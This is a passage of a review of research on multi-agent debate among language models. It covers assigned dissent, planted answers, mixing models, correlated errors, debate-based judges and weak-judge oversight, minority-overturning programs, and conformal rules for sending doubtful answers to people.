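For each turn, the software assigned a friendly, neutral or hostile tone. The friendly instruction was to look for common ground and concede readily when a peer had a good point. The hostile instruction was to stress-test every position, including the agent's own, and to agree only if convinced after trying hard to refute the other side. With each reply, the agent also reported how far it agreed with the message it was answering and which survey option it now preferred, but its peers saw only the reply.

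Across all groups, agents reported strong agreement in 70.7% to 96.3% of replies under friendly instructions and 9.5% to 19.3% under hostile ones. The table gives the results for debates between two agents.

| Models | Tone | Strongly agree | Leaning agree | Leaning disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terra only | Friendly | 92.3% | 2.0% | 5.7% |
| Terra only | Hostile | 16.7% | 71.3% | 12.0% |
| Three GPT-5.6 models | Friendly | 81.0% | 6.0% | 13.0% |
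| Three GPT-5.6 models | Hostile | 19.3% | 57.7% | 23.0% |
| Three developers | Friendly | 70.7% | 15.3% | 14.0% |
| Three developers | Hostile | 9.7% | 46.0% | 43.7% |

Given the hostile instruction, copies of one model mostly still agreed but added reservations. They leaned towards disagreement in 12.0% of replies, compared with 43.7% for models from different developers. Strong disagreement appeared in only 9 of 7,797 replies. A separate model rated replies without seeing the agents' own ratings or instructions. Its ratings matched theirs in 82% to 92% of the replies it checked, so the change in tone was also visible in the text.

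In one debate, Terra and Inkling both completely disagreed that a university education is more important for a boy than for a girl. Under a hostile instruction, Terra agreed with Inkling's conclusion but objected that university doesn't suit everyone and isn't a fundamental right. Inkling accepted both objections but kept its answer.

Such exchanges rarely changed the agents' choices. Their last option matched their first in 92.2% to 96.6% of comparisons, depending on the group. Agents that switched had usually conceded a point. In pairs of Terra copies, an agent that strongly agreed with a peer's objection switched in all 16 cases, while an agent that continued to disagree switched about 2% of the time. In a mixed pair, Terra first answered that homosexuality was not a moral issue. It switched to "morally acceptable" after Inkling argued that the survey question was really about whether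 people approve of gay relationships.

Qian then tested assigned dissent in 300 cases with pairs of agents from different developers. One agent received an order, hidden from its peer, to oppose the main conclusion of the message it was answering. In their replies, 76.0% of the peers leaned towards disagreement, compared with 25.7% when the same debates continued without the order. But only 7.7% changed their option, compared with 6.4% without the order.

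In the ordinary debates between these models, agents switched answers after about 20 of the 176 turns (11%) in which a peer objected without being told to. Required objections therefore seem to have been somewhat less effective than voluntary ones, as expected if many of them attacked answers that the objecting agent would otherwise have accepted. The difference is small, and the two sets of debates are not strictly comparable.

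The compulsory objections weakened Qwen's support for its own reasoning. On a scale from 1 to 7, Qwen rated its agreement with its earlier statement at an average of 6.76 after neutral filler text, 6.26 after an ordinary reply and 5.54 after a compulsory objection. Inkling's rating hardly changed.

### Why these answers were so stable

This stability is compatible with the near-unanimity that Batra and colleagues observed after twelve rounds, because they counted divided groups that came to agree, whereas Qian counted agents that changed their option, including agents that had agreed with their peers from the start.

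Suppose two copies disagree on 10% of questions, and one of them switches to the other's answer every time. Agreement rises from 90% to 100%, but only 5% of the answers change. In pairs of Terra copies, between 4.5% and 6.2% of answers changed. A low rate of change is therefore compatible with nearly complete convergence among the few pairs that disagreed.

The procedure also favoured stable answers. Agents in a standard debate are asked for an updated answer, but Qian's agents were told not to change their position merely because they had to report it. They could also see their own first answers. Qwen gave its chosen option a probability of 45.9% when it read only the question and 93.0% once its own answer was in its context. Reasoning was turned off for both measurements, so the lower figure may understate how firmly Qwen would choose that option after thinking. Finally, survey questions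 have no correct answer, so no agent could win by finding a mistake in a calculation.

Qian concludes that designers should give agents different information, environments or tools instead of relying on differences in behaviour. The experiment didn't test this, but the recommendation fits the case in which Terra switched after its peer raised a consideration missing from Terra's reasoning.

### Planting different first answers

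An operator can also give agents different starting answers and let them change those answers during the debate. Koupaee, Vincent and colleagues (2025) used this method in *Faithful, Unfaithful or Ambiguous?* to check whether summaries were faithful to their source texts. They had noticed that language models miss many errors in fluent summaries but can often explain what is wrong once told that a summary is unfaithful.

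Four copies of Llama 3 70B each received a made-up record of a discussion about whether a summary was faithful. In it, two agents called the summary faithful and two called it unfaithful, and the record presented one of these statements as the copy's own. The prompt then asked the copy only to evaluate the summary. After the first round, the made-up statements were removed from the record, and the copies continued with the arguments they had actually made.

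On summaries of interviews, debate without planted answers missed 72.4% of the unfaithful summaries and wrongly flagged 1.3% of the faithful ones. Planting answers lowered the miss rate to 50.9% but raised the false alarm rate to 16.0%. The average of the accuracies on faithful and unfaithful summaries rose from 63.1% to 66.6%, and on three other sets of summaries it rose by 4.9 to 6.6 points.

Some of this gain may come from strictness alone. The copies had accepted nearly everything, so almost any change that made them stricter would have caught more errors, with a modest increase in false alarms. Koupaee and colleagues didn't compare planting with an instruction to be stricter, which would have taken less compute than a debate.

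A further test by Koupaee and colleagues supports this suspicion. They ran groups of five copies with uneven starting answers and combined the results of several separate debates.

| Planted answers | Unfaithful summaries missed | Faithful summaries flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 3 unfaithful, 2 faithful | 37.1% | 23.3% |
| 2 unfaithful, 3 faithful | 71.6% | 4.0% |

Changing a single invented statement nearly doubled the share of errors that the groups missed. The statements were assigned without looking at the summaries, so they contained no information about which ones were faulty, but the groups still moved towards the invented majority. Planting answers to create disagreement can therefore also create conformity. An even split avoids favouring one side but requires an even number of agents.

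### Combining agreeable and combative agents

In *Peacemaker or Troublemaker*, Yao, Shang and colleagues (2025) wrote eight versions of an agent's instructions. The versions ranged from a troublemaker that reasons independently and is willing to disagree to a peacemaker that seeks harmony even when that makes it less accurate. Agents running Qwen3-32B or Llama 3.3 70B then debated multiple-choice questions in groups of two or three.

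The main measure covers debates in which the agents disagree and at least one is right. The disagreement "collapses" if the agents don't end up unanimous on the right answer. The name is slightly misleading, because the measure also counts debates in which the agents continue to disagree. The rates below are for copies of one model without any instructions about agreeableness.

| | Two copies | Three copies |
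|---|---|---|
| Qwen, MMLU-Pro | 62.7% | 31.7% |
| Llama, MMLU-Pro | 62.1% | 36.6% |
| Qwen, CommonsenseQA | 81.7% | 43.4% |
| Llama, CommonsenseQA | 86.4% | 49.4% |

Teams performed worst when every member was highly agreeable, and best when they combined peacemakers with troublemakers. Yao and colleagues suggest that this mix keeps some opposition while still letting the debate reach a conclusion.

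For two copies, a simpler mechanism could produce part of this advantage. Suppose a troublemaker never changes its answer and a peacemaker always adopts the troublemaker's. If their instructions don't affect their first answers, each is equally likely to be the one that starts out right. The pair then ends up unanimous on the right answer in half of the disagreements, a collapse rate of 50%. That is better than any two-copy rate in the table, although neither agent has evaluated an argument. A mixed pair would have to do better than 50% to show that a combative agent improves the reasoning.

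The combination that scores best may also have been lucky. Eight levels of agreeableness allow 36 different pairs, and the best-scoring pair will usually score lower on new questions.

### A single dissenter

An agent assigned to disagree often faces the rest of the team alone. In Hao and colleagues' experiments, even a lone peer with the right answer had little influence, and an agent that must oppose the majority will rarely have the right answer. If the majority is right on 80% of four-option questions, its opponent is wrong on all of those. If the opponent picks at random among the other three options, it is right on a third of the remaining 20%, or less than 7% of all questions.

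When the copies' first answers differ, the team already has authentic dissent, and the operator can ask the other agents to examine the minority's reasons without assigning an opponent. An assigned opponent adds a missing opposing view only when the first answers are unanimous.

The team is also most likely to be right on those questions. In Wang and colleagues' mixed team, about 5% of the questions with unanimous first answers ended in wrong unanimity, so an opponent would have attacked roughly 18 right answers for every wrong one. The other agents should then switch only if convincing objections are at least 18 times as common against wrong answers as against right ones. That may be realistic if the agents can test an objection, for example by running a program to see whether it fails, but it is much less likely if they can only judge how persuasive the objection sounds.

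## Mixing different models

Telling a copy to disagree can't give it knowledge that its weights lack. Models from different developers may disagree without being told to, which would give the team authentic dissent. The hope is that models trained differently will make different mistakes, so that another model in the team gives the right answer when every copy of one model would give the same wrong one.

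Many debates fail because no agent corrects the others' wrong assumptions. For *M3MAD-Bench*, Li, Duan and colleagues (2026) examined 100 failed debates by hand. In 65 of them, the agents had reinforced one another's wrong assumptions. In another 17, a right answer came up but was not chosen as the final answer.

The model in the earlier example is right 90% of the time on three quarters of questions, but only 10% of the time on the quarter that mislead it. A majority vote among copies of this model is right at most 75% of the time, however many copies vote. If three different models each had this record, but the questions that misled one were unrelated to those that misled the others, their majority would be right 78.4% of the time. A majority of nine such models would be right 90% of the time.

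### Three possible gains

A mixed team can beat a team of copies because one of its models is better. In that case, a team of copies of the better model should do at least as well. A mixed team can also gain because its members' errors overlap less, so a vote corrects more of them. This gain is present when a vote among several models beats a vote over the same number of answers from the best one. Debate adds to the team's performance only if the team also does better with debate than the same models do by voting on the same number of answers without it.

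Independent errors don't help if the added models are much weaker. Suppose one model is right 90% of the time on two-option questions, two others are right 60% of the time, and their errors are fully independent. Their majority is right 79.2% of the time, so the operator would do better to use the strong model alone. Even when both weaker models disagree with the strong one, the odds are 4 to 1 that the strong one is right.

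Early studies favoured teams of different models. In *ReConcile* (2024), Chen, Saha and Bansal reported that round-table discussion among different language models improved their reasoning. Hegazy (2024) reached a similar conclusion in *Diversity of Thought Elicits Stronger Reasoning Capabilities in Multi-Agent Debate Frameworks*. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Overvaluing Multi-Agent Debate*, criticised same-model debate and recommended mixing models instead. Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026), in *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, describe mixing models as the most consistently positive explanation in this literature for debate's gains. Any of the three gains could produce such results, but only the third is a reason to have the models discuss their answers with each other.

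### How much the errors of different models overlap

Kim and colleagues found that different models often choose the same wrong option, and that this overlap is greater among more accurate models. This may be because accurate models make few ordinary errors, so a larger share of their errors comes from misleading questions. Mistakes in the answer key would have the same effect, because every model that gives the true answer then counts as making the same error.

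*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.391 among nine models that judged how one sentence relates logically to another. The nine are therefore equivalent to about 2.2 independent voters, calculated as 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391). The first five judges provide 90% of that, and adding more judges with the same average correlation could not raise the total above about 2.6.

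Answers from copies of one model usually overlap more than answers from different models. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) reports correlations of 0.53 to 0.97 among repeated answers from a single model, which would limit any number of copies to the equivalent of 1.0 to 1.9 independent voters. The comparison is rough because the tasks differ, but it suggests that mixing models provides some independence, though much less than the number of models implies.

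*Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) gives a lower estimate, with five models equivalent to about 1.6 independent evaluations. That figure probably understates their independence. It is based on comparing how much the number of "yes" votes varied between packages with the variation expected if the models voted at random. Models that agree because they are all right therefore count as dependent, and five perfect models would count as one independent evaluation.

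Models from different companies can make the same mistakes, partly because their training data overlap. Every developer has access to much of the same public text, including its common misconceptions. Some models are also built from another company's model. DeepSeek, for example, made its R1-Distill-Qwen models by training Alibaba's Qwen weights further on answers from its own R1 model. The models in a team of Qwen and R1-Distill-Qwen would therefore share their original weights, despite coming from different developers.

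Models' errors can also correlate because some questions are harder for every model. Suppose that several models are each right 95% of the time on half of the questions and 55% on the other half, with independent errors on any given question. Across all the questions, their errors still correlate at about 0.21. This kind of correlation doesn't require a shared misconception, and a large enough vote would still give the right answer on both halves. Kim and colleagues' finding is more worrying, because models that choose the same wrong option can outvote the ones that are right.

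How much two models agree depends partly on whether the same company developed them. Ferreira and colleagues had four models check claims in biographies and measured agreement on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Two OpenAI models of very different sizes scored 0.76, while pairs from different companies scored between 0.32 and 0.57.

### Debate against a vote by the same models

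Ferreira and colleagues also ran the most direct test of whether debate helps a mixed team. They drew teams from 19 open models, most of them small, and gave them 100 questions each from arithmetic, school mathematics (GSM8K), MMLU and CommonsenseQA. Three agents debating for three rounds produce nine answers, so the researchers compared each three-agent team with a vote over nine separate answers from the same models in the same proportions. For teams of five, the vote was over fifteen answers. The table gives average accuracy.

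| Models in the team | Teams | Debate | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three | 80 | 88.4% | 89.4% |
| Two, with the stronger used twice | 15 | 83.0% | 85.7% |
| Two, with the weaker used twice | 15 | 79.8% | 81.4% |
| Four, with the strongest used twice | 20 | 91.9% | 91.8% |
| Four, with the weakest used twice | 20 | 90.5% | 90.0% |

(The paper gives the total as 230 teams, but these rows add up to 150.)

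For the three-model teams, voting had a small but reliable one-point lead over debate, and a second set of questions produced nearly the same gap. Debate beat voting in only 83 of 320 comparisons, each of which covered one team on one test. Ferreira and colleagues had already corrected a fault that made debate look worse than it was. Long transcripts had overflowed some models' context windows, producing empty answers that the software scored as wrong. In same-model teams, this fault explained nearly all of debate's apparent deficit.

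Mixed teams overturned 63.7% of their wrong initial majorities through the exchange, compared with 42.9% for teams of copies. In ten mixed teams that the researchers followed round by round, accuracy rose from 84.6% in the initial vote to 87.2% after one exchange, then stayed about the same. But using the same computation to generate more independent answers corrected at least as many errors as the exchange did.

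Ferreira and colleagues identified 19 cases in which a team of weaker models was at least 10 points more accurate after debate than its best member was alone. The average gain was 13.5 points. In the same cases, the vote gained 16.4 points, even though the researchers had selected them because debate did well in them. Most of the improvement therefore came from combining the models' answers, which doesn't require a discussion.

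More capable teams were more accurate whether they debated or voted. After debate, teams of three strong models averaged 93.7% accuracy, teams of three medium-strength models 87.0%, and teams of three weak models 75.6%. In three-model teams, voting beat debate by 1.04 points, and by 1.35 points when each model's vote was weighted according to its accuracy when working alone.

The few results in debate's favour came mainly from stronger or larger teams. Teams of three strong models gained 0.4 points over their vote, and the four-model teams that used their weakest member twice gained 2.8 points on MMLU. With so many comparisons, these gains could be due to chance. They could also mean that capable models make better use of one another's reasons, but a study of small models can't settle that. Chen, Niu and colleagues found that pairs of different models beat a vote when looking for errors in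 AI-written answers, a task unlike any that Ferreira and colleagues tested.

### Between the best model and the worst

Li and colleagues compared mixed teams with teams of copies using three debate methods. One was standard peer debate, one assigned an opponent, and one gave each agent a different way of reasoning. The models had 7 to 8 billion parameters. The table shows average accuracy on three text-only tests and three that combined text with images.

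| Test and method | Worst same-model team | Mixed team | Best same-model team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text, standard debate | 63.6% | 72.9% | 72.9% |
| Text, assigned opponent | 45.9% | 62.4% | 66.2% |
| Text, different ways of reasoning | 54.1% | 66.3% | 67.0% |
| Images, standard debate | 29.3% | 61.9% | 62.6% |
| Images, assigned opponent | 27.3% | 49.6% | 46.0% |
| Images, different ways of reasoning | 26.3% | 58.3% | 63.2% |

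The mixed team fell between the worst and best same-model teams in four of the six rows, tied with the best in one and beat it in another. An operator who knows which model is best for a task would usually gain nothing by mixing. But the mixed team was closer to the best than to the worst in every row, so mixing can protect an operator who doesn't know against a poor choice. Li and colleagues didn't compare the mixed teams with a vote by the same mix of models without debate, so voting alone might give the same protection.

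*The Cost of Consensus* reports less favourable results. Each of its mixed teams had five copies of one small model and five of another. The table compares each mixed team with a team of ten copies of its more accurate model.

| Team and test | Mixed, debate | Mixed, self-reflection | Best copies, debate | Best copies, self-reflection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen and Llama, GSM-Hard | 33.7% | 35.0% | 58.8% | 61.0% |
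| Qwen and Llama, MMLU-Hard | 48.3% | 51.7% | 60.7% | 66.7% |
| Llama and Ministral, GSM-Hard | 62.0% | 50.0% | 39.3% | 48.3% |
| Llama and Ministral, MMLU-Hard | 48.0% | 54.5% | 62.0% | 65.3% |

The mixed team did worse in six of the eight comparisons, but the two comparisons in the first row are hard to trust. Before any exchange, at least one of the ten agents in the mixed team was right on only 19.3% of the problems, compared with 39.7% for ten Qwen copies and 45.3% for ten Llama copies. Five Qwen and five Llama copies should have done about as well as ten of either, so the mixed team probably had harder problems or different settings.

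On MMLU-Hard, adding Llama to either of the other models lowered scores by 11 to 15 points. Llama was the weakest of the three on this test and supplied half of each team's votes. Mixing didn't noticeably weaken the majority's influence, although Okawa's model of debate suggested it might. After debate, 65% to 85% of the agents in mixed teams gave the previous round's most common answer, similar to the range for teams of Qwen or Llama copies.

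The large exception is Llama with Ministral on GSM-Hard, where the mixed team scored 62.0% after debate. Its lead over the same-model debates is partly due to their poor results, especially among Ministral copies, which gave up most of their right answers. But the mixed team's score after debate was also 12 points higher than its own score after self-reflection, and nearly 14 points higher than that of Ministral copies after self-reflection, so debating with each other seems to have helped.

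The agents also found right answers none of them had at first. At least one agent was right on 54.0% of the problems before the debate and on 67.0% after it, compared with 63.0% after self-reflection. Perhaps Ministral's copies could follow Llama's calculations more easily than each other's, or were less likely to abandon right answers when Llama was present. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations. It covered only 100 problems, so the 62.0% has a standard error of about 5 points, and the same pair of models did poorly on MMLU-Hard.

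### Replacing one copy with another model

In *Heterogeneous LLM Debate Under Adversarial Peers*, Nilayam, Ramanna and colleagues (2026) replaced one of three copies with a different model that also tried to answer correctly, then measured how the remaining copies revised their answers after the first exchange. The large models worked on difficult competition problems and the small ones on GSM8K. The table gives each kind of change as a share of all cases with readable answers. Changes to a wrong answer include moves from one wrong answer to another.

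| Copies and their peer | Changed to the right answer | Changed to a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, only copies | 1.3% | 11.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B with gpt-oss-120b | 27.3% | 14.8% |
| GPT-4.1, only copies | 4.7% | 13.2% |
| GPT-4.1 with gpt-oss-120b | 8.5% | 12.1% |
| Llama 1B, only copies | 6.1% | 32.0% |
| Llama 1B with Gemma 2B | 10.8% | 32.1% |

Nilayam and colleagues emphasise that a smaller share of the changes ended in a wrong answer, down from 89% to 35% for Llama 3.1 70B. The table shows that this share fell almost entirely because corrections became more common. Changes to a wrong answer were about as frequent as before, and slightly more frequent for Llama 3.1 70B.

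By the last round, the Llama 3.1 70B agents were right 71% of the time with gpt-oss-120b in the group and 42% of the time without it. The improvement may have little to do with diversity, because gpt-oss-120b, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, is newer than Llama 3.1 and probably much better at mathematics. If the Llama agents improved because they had a stronger peer, the operator could have used that peer's answer directly. Separating the effect of diversity from that of accuracy would require a peer from another developer that is no more accurate than Llama.

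### Variety in creative work

On tasks such as proposing research ideas, an operator may want several good, different answers. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Creative Generation via Multi-Agent Debate*, tested whether debate reduces that variety even when every agent runs a model from a different family. Teams combining Llama, Mistral, Qwen, Gemma and OLMo models were asked to propose scientific ideas from a single keyword and to solve practical problems with a few everyday objects.

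The researchers ran the whole procedure repeatedly on each prompt and compared five final outputs at a time. They measured variety with the Vendi score, which estimates how many distinct outputs a set contains, from 1 if all five mean the same to 5 if they have nothing in common. The score is exp(−Σ λ ln λ), where the λs are the eigenvalues of the matrix of pairwise similarities divided by the number of outputs. For example, two outputs with a similarity of 0.5 give eigenvalues of 0.75 and 0.25 and count as about 1.75 distinct outputs.

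| Method | Ideas, quality | Ideas, variety | Practical problems, quality | Practical problems, variety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No debate | 79.2 | 3.41 | 78.8 | 2.89 |
| Debate | 85.6 | 3.29 | 84.1 | 2.63 |
| Modified debate | 84.3 | 3.91 | 84.2 | 3.08 |

Without debate, a judge model chose the best of the five agents' separate responses. Debate improved quality, as rated by another AI model, but reduced variety on both tasks. This reduction was small compared with the effect of mixing, so a mixed team produced more varied work after debating than five copies of Qwen3-8B did without debating. The copies scored 2.58 for variety on ideas and 1.52 on practical problems without debate, and 2.47 and 1.48 with it.

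The modified procedure gives each agent a lasting style of thinking, such as analytical or emotional, and shows it only the two peer responses that differ most from its own. In mixed teams, this made responses more varied than they were without debate and kept most or all of the gain in quality. Some of the added variety was less useful because it came from responses that were less relevant or ignored a constraint.

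The higher scores come partly from the thinking styles making the responses more varied from the start, and not only from the agents losing less variety as they debate. Nguyen and colleagues tested the two changes separately only with copies of Qwen. The thinking styles gave those copies more varied first responses, but limiting which peers they read did more to slow the loss of variety during the debate.

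## Judges, confidence weights and limits on what agents see

An operator without a better or more independent model can still change how a team of copies reaches its decision. The operator can replace the final vote with a judge, use software to overrule some majorities, or send doubtful questions to a person. The operator can also change the debate itself by giving confident agents more weight or restricting which peers each agent reads. Researchers have tested some of these methods only on teams of different models, so their value for copies is partly inferred.

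### A judge in place of the vote

A judge agent reads the question and the debate transcript and returns one answer, usually after a fixed number of rounds, although the judge in Liang and colleagues' experiments could end the debate early. A judge can choose one agent's good argument over a bad argument shared by two others, but only if it can tell which is better.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested judges on questions about science fiction stories. Two copies of GPT-4 Turbo read the story and argued for opposite answers over three rounds. The judge saw only their arguments, with quotations that software had checked against the text. In a comparison called consultancy, a single model argued for one answer, which was wrong half the time, and the judge could question it.

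| What the judge had | AI judge | Human judges |
|---|---|---|
| The question only | 48% | 60% |
| Consultancy | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |

These debates gave the judge two advantages that peer debate lacks. The debaters had information that the judge didn't, and one of them always argued for the right answer. A judge that is another copy of the model knows nothing the debaters don't, and if they all give the same wrong answer, it has no correct one to choose.

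Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, extended the test to nine sets of questions, with Gemini 1.5 Pro as the debater. When only the debaters could see a source text, debate helped all but the weakest judge, though judges did better still when they read the text themselves. When judge and debaters had the same information, debate helped little or not at all. The arrangement closest to a team of copies with a copy as judge was a Gemini 1.5 Pro judge reading a debate between copies of itself. On text questions where it had the same information as the debaters, this judge was less accurate after reading the debate than when it answered directly.

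### When a critic helps the judge

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, AI judges weaker than the debaters did not benefit from debate. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) found that such judges can benefit under certain conditions. One agent proposed a solution to a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle, and a second agent running the same model decided whether it agreed. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. Because the second agent was free to agree, any dissent was genuine.

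The table shows how much the judge's macro-F1 improved compared with consultancy, in which the proposer chose and defended its own solution without a critic. Macro-F1 averages how well the judge identifies correct solutions and how well it identifies wrong ones, on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Proposer and critic | Judge | Task | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 |
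| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 |

In the three successful pairs, judges approved 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong solutions. The critics in these pairs were clearly better than the judges at recognizing wrong solutions, and the judges checked the critics' claims. In the other two pairs, critic and judge were about equally good at this, and the judge checked less after seeing the critic's objection, which it treated as evidence in itself. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, and the size of the gain also depends on the prompt. With a simpler prompt, the large Qwen pair gained only 7.3 points.

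Elasky and colleagues didn't test a judge running the same model as the critic. Such a judge would differ from the critic only in its prompt, so the first condition would probably fail. When the critic is the better judge, an operator who only wants accuracy could use its verdict directly. A separate judge is more useful to someone who doesn't trust the stronger model.

Almost all of the benefit came from the critic's opening statement. Removing the later rebuttals made no measurable difference, just as Kenton and colleagues found none when they reduced three turns to one. A solution, one critique and a verdict therefore worked as well as a full debate and used less compute.

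### Judges that share the debaters' errors

A judge from a different company may still share the debaters' mistakes. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how alike two models are by how often they agree beyond what their accuracy would produce by chance:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

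Suppose two models each answer 70% of four-option questions correctly. By chance, both would be right on 49% of questions and both wrong on 9%. They would pick the same wrong option on a third of that 9%, so they would agree on 52% of questions in total. If they agree on 76%, their similarity is (0.76 − 0.52)/(1 − 0.52), or 0.5.

Goel and colleagues had nine models judge free-text answers from 39 others without an answer key. All nine gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, and correlations of 0.35 to 0.65 remained after controlling for the accuracy of the model being judged. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although accuracy on the multiple-choice version was 41% for Qwen2.5-7B and 51% for Llama-3.1-70B.

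This could happen without the judges recognizing a related model. A judge with no answer key relies on its own knowledge, so it tends to approve answers it would have given, including wrong ones. A judge that is a copy of the debaters is an extreme case. It can catch an error that one debater made by chance, but on a question that misleads the model, it will probably approve the wrong answer. Goel and colleagues, like Kim and colleagues, found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, so newer judges won't necessarily be more independent.

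Using several judges helps less than one would expect from their number. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten model judges, making them equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones. In up to 28% of its comparisons between two AI systems, one looked significantly better only if the researchers ignored the shared errors. In *SLMJury* (2026), the best of ten three-judge panels scored 89.61%, only 0.06 points above the best single judge. When the judges debated one another, the panel never did better than its strongest member alone.

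Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of questions with trusted answers to find out which mistakes the judges share, then choosing the voting method on that basis. The next two methods also need questions with known answers.

### Overruling the majority

In *Minority Sentinel*, He, Qiao and colleagues (2026) describe a program of the same name that decides whether to adopt the minority's answer when a debate ends 2 to 1. They developed it on debates between GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5. After two rounds of exchange, the models were still split 2 to 1 on 686 of 1,754 questions, and the minority was right on 175 of those 686.

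The program estimates the probability that the minority is right, without trying to answer the question itself. It uses 22 measurements of the debate, such as how often agents endorsed each side's reasoning, whether the minority kept its position, and whether it offered new arguments. GPT-4o provides eight of these, including a score for each side's reasoning. A set of decision trees, trained on debates with known correct answers, calculates the probability from the measurements. If the probability exceeds a threshold, the program overturns the majority.

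| Method | Wrong majorities corrected | Right majorities overturned | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always follow the minority | 175 | 511 | −19.16 points |
| GPT-4o as judge | 70 | 94 | −1.37 points |
| Minority Sentinel | 39 | 9 | +1.71 points |

He and colleagues attribute the judge's failure to blind spots it shares with the debaters. But the judge could partly tell right minorities from wrong ones, since 43% of the minorities it supported were right, compared with 26% of all minorities. Right majorities were 2.9 times as common as wrong ones, so overturning helps only if a method overturns wrong majorities at more than 2.9 times the rate of right ones. The judge, GPT-4o, overturned 40% of the wrong majorities and 18% of the right ones, a ratio of about 2.2. For Minority Sentinel the ratio was nearly 13. The judge may have failed largely because it overturned majorities too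 readily, and a threshold like Minority Sentinel's might have helped.

The program's gain varied widely by subject. It made 11 changes on school mathematics, all correct, but only one on a test of what pronouns refer to. Some of the overall gain may be luck, because the researchers chose a separate threshold for each of the six tests using the same predictions they then used to measure the gain. The best single threshold for all six gave a gain of 1.08 points.

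The program needs some agents to still disagree when the debate ends. Copies of one model often end up unanimous, which is the main obstacle to using the program with them. An operator could apply the same idea to the agents' first answers, but most of the measurements would be unavailable because they describe how the agents behaved during the exchange.

### Holding back doubtful answers

Wang and colleagues, who measured how often a mixed team converged on a wrong answer, proposed a rule for catching those cases. The rule doesn't try to correct the answer. It decides whether the software should act on it or send the question to a person, in four steps:

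1. Each agent states a probability for every option, and the software averages them.
2. On practice questions with known answers, the software records the average probability that the team gave to the right answer.
3. It sets a cut-off low enough that the right answer clears it on about 95% of the practice questions.
4. On a new question, every option above the cut-off remains plausible. If only one remains, the software acts on it. If several remain, a person chooses among them, and if none remains, a person reviews the whole question.

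Statisticians call this method conformal prediction. If new questions resemble the practice questions, the right answer will be among the plausible options at least 95% of the time on average, no matter how badly the agents estimate their own confidence.

Suppose the team's average is 85% for option A and 10% for option B. After three rounds of debate, the cut-off in mathematics was 26%, so only A would remain and the software would act on it. In law the cut-off was 0.3%, so both options, and perhaps others, would remain. On average, 6.9 of the ten options remained for each law question.

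The table shows how often the rule held back unanimous answers because several options remained plausible.

| Subject | Wrong unanimous answers held back | Right unanimous answers held back |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 11.4% | 0.6% |
| Physics | 70.7% | 8.4% |
| Engineering | 88.0% | 41.1% |
| Law | 97.5% | 95.9% |
| All eight subjects | 81.9% | 31.9% |

Overall, the rule held back about 480 wrong answers and 1,095 right ones. About 4% of the remaining unanimous answers were wrong, compared with 14.6% of all unanimous answers. In law, it held back nearly everything, so it hardly separated right answers from wrong ones. In mathematics, it let 31 of 35 unanimous errors through. The team was already right on about 95% of mathematics questions, so the rule could meet its 95% target while catching almost no errors. An operator would need to set a stricter target to catch more.

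The guarantee also covers only the set of plausible options, so an answer that is the only one left may be right less than 95% of the time. It applies to a round chosen in advance, but not if the software stops at the first round in which one option remains. With that stopping rule, the software settled only 6.2% of law questions by itself.

A simpler rule, which held back any answer with an average probability below 95%, worked about as well. It caught 79.4% of the unanimous errors and delayed 26.8% of the right answers. The conformal rule adds its guarantee and a short list of options for the reviewer.

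The cut-offs also suggest that debate further reduced the agents' confidence in the right answer on the questions that misled the team most. Keeping the right answer among the plausible options on 95% of law questions required a cut-off of 2.0% before the debate and 0.3% after three rounds. In health the cut-off fell from 3.0% to 0.8%, while in mathematics it barely changed.

Wang and colleagues tested two mixed teams. The guarantee would also hold for copies of one model, but the rule could be much less useful. If copies are nearly certain of their wrong answers, as the GPT-4o agents were, the cut-off has to fall almost to zero, and the rule would then probably send many easy questions to a person as well.

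### Varied first answers and weighted peers

In *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made two changes to debate among five copies of a model. They sampled ten answers and started the debate with five, chosen to include as many different answers as possible. They also trained the copies to state their confidence from 0 to 10 and to take their peers' confidence into account.

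The first change makes it more likely that at least one agent starts with the right answer. The share of questions where this happens rose from 79% to 91% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 74% to 90% for Llama-3.1-8B. But the change also discards information about how common each answer was. If six of the ten samples give the right answer and the other four each give a different wrong answer, a vote easily picks the right one. The selection would keep one sample of each answer, so only one of the five agents would start the debate with the right answer.

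The second change addresses Choi and colleagues' theorem that debate among identical agents leaves their average belief unchanged. In their model, each response adds 1 to the weight an agent gives that answer. An agent with a weight of 2 on the right answer and 1 on a wrong one therefore still has a 67% belief in the right answer after reading two right responses and one wrong one. If right responses are more confident and each add 1.5, while wrong ones add 0.5, the weights become 5 and 1.5, and the belief rises to 77%. If wrong responses are the more confident ones, the belief falls to 55%. Zhu and colleagues prove that weighting responses by confidence raises the average belief in the right answer if more confident answers are more often right.

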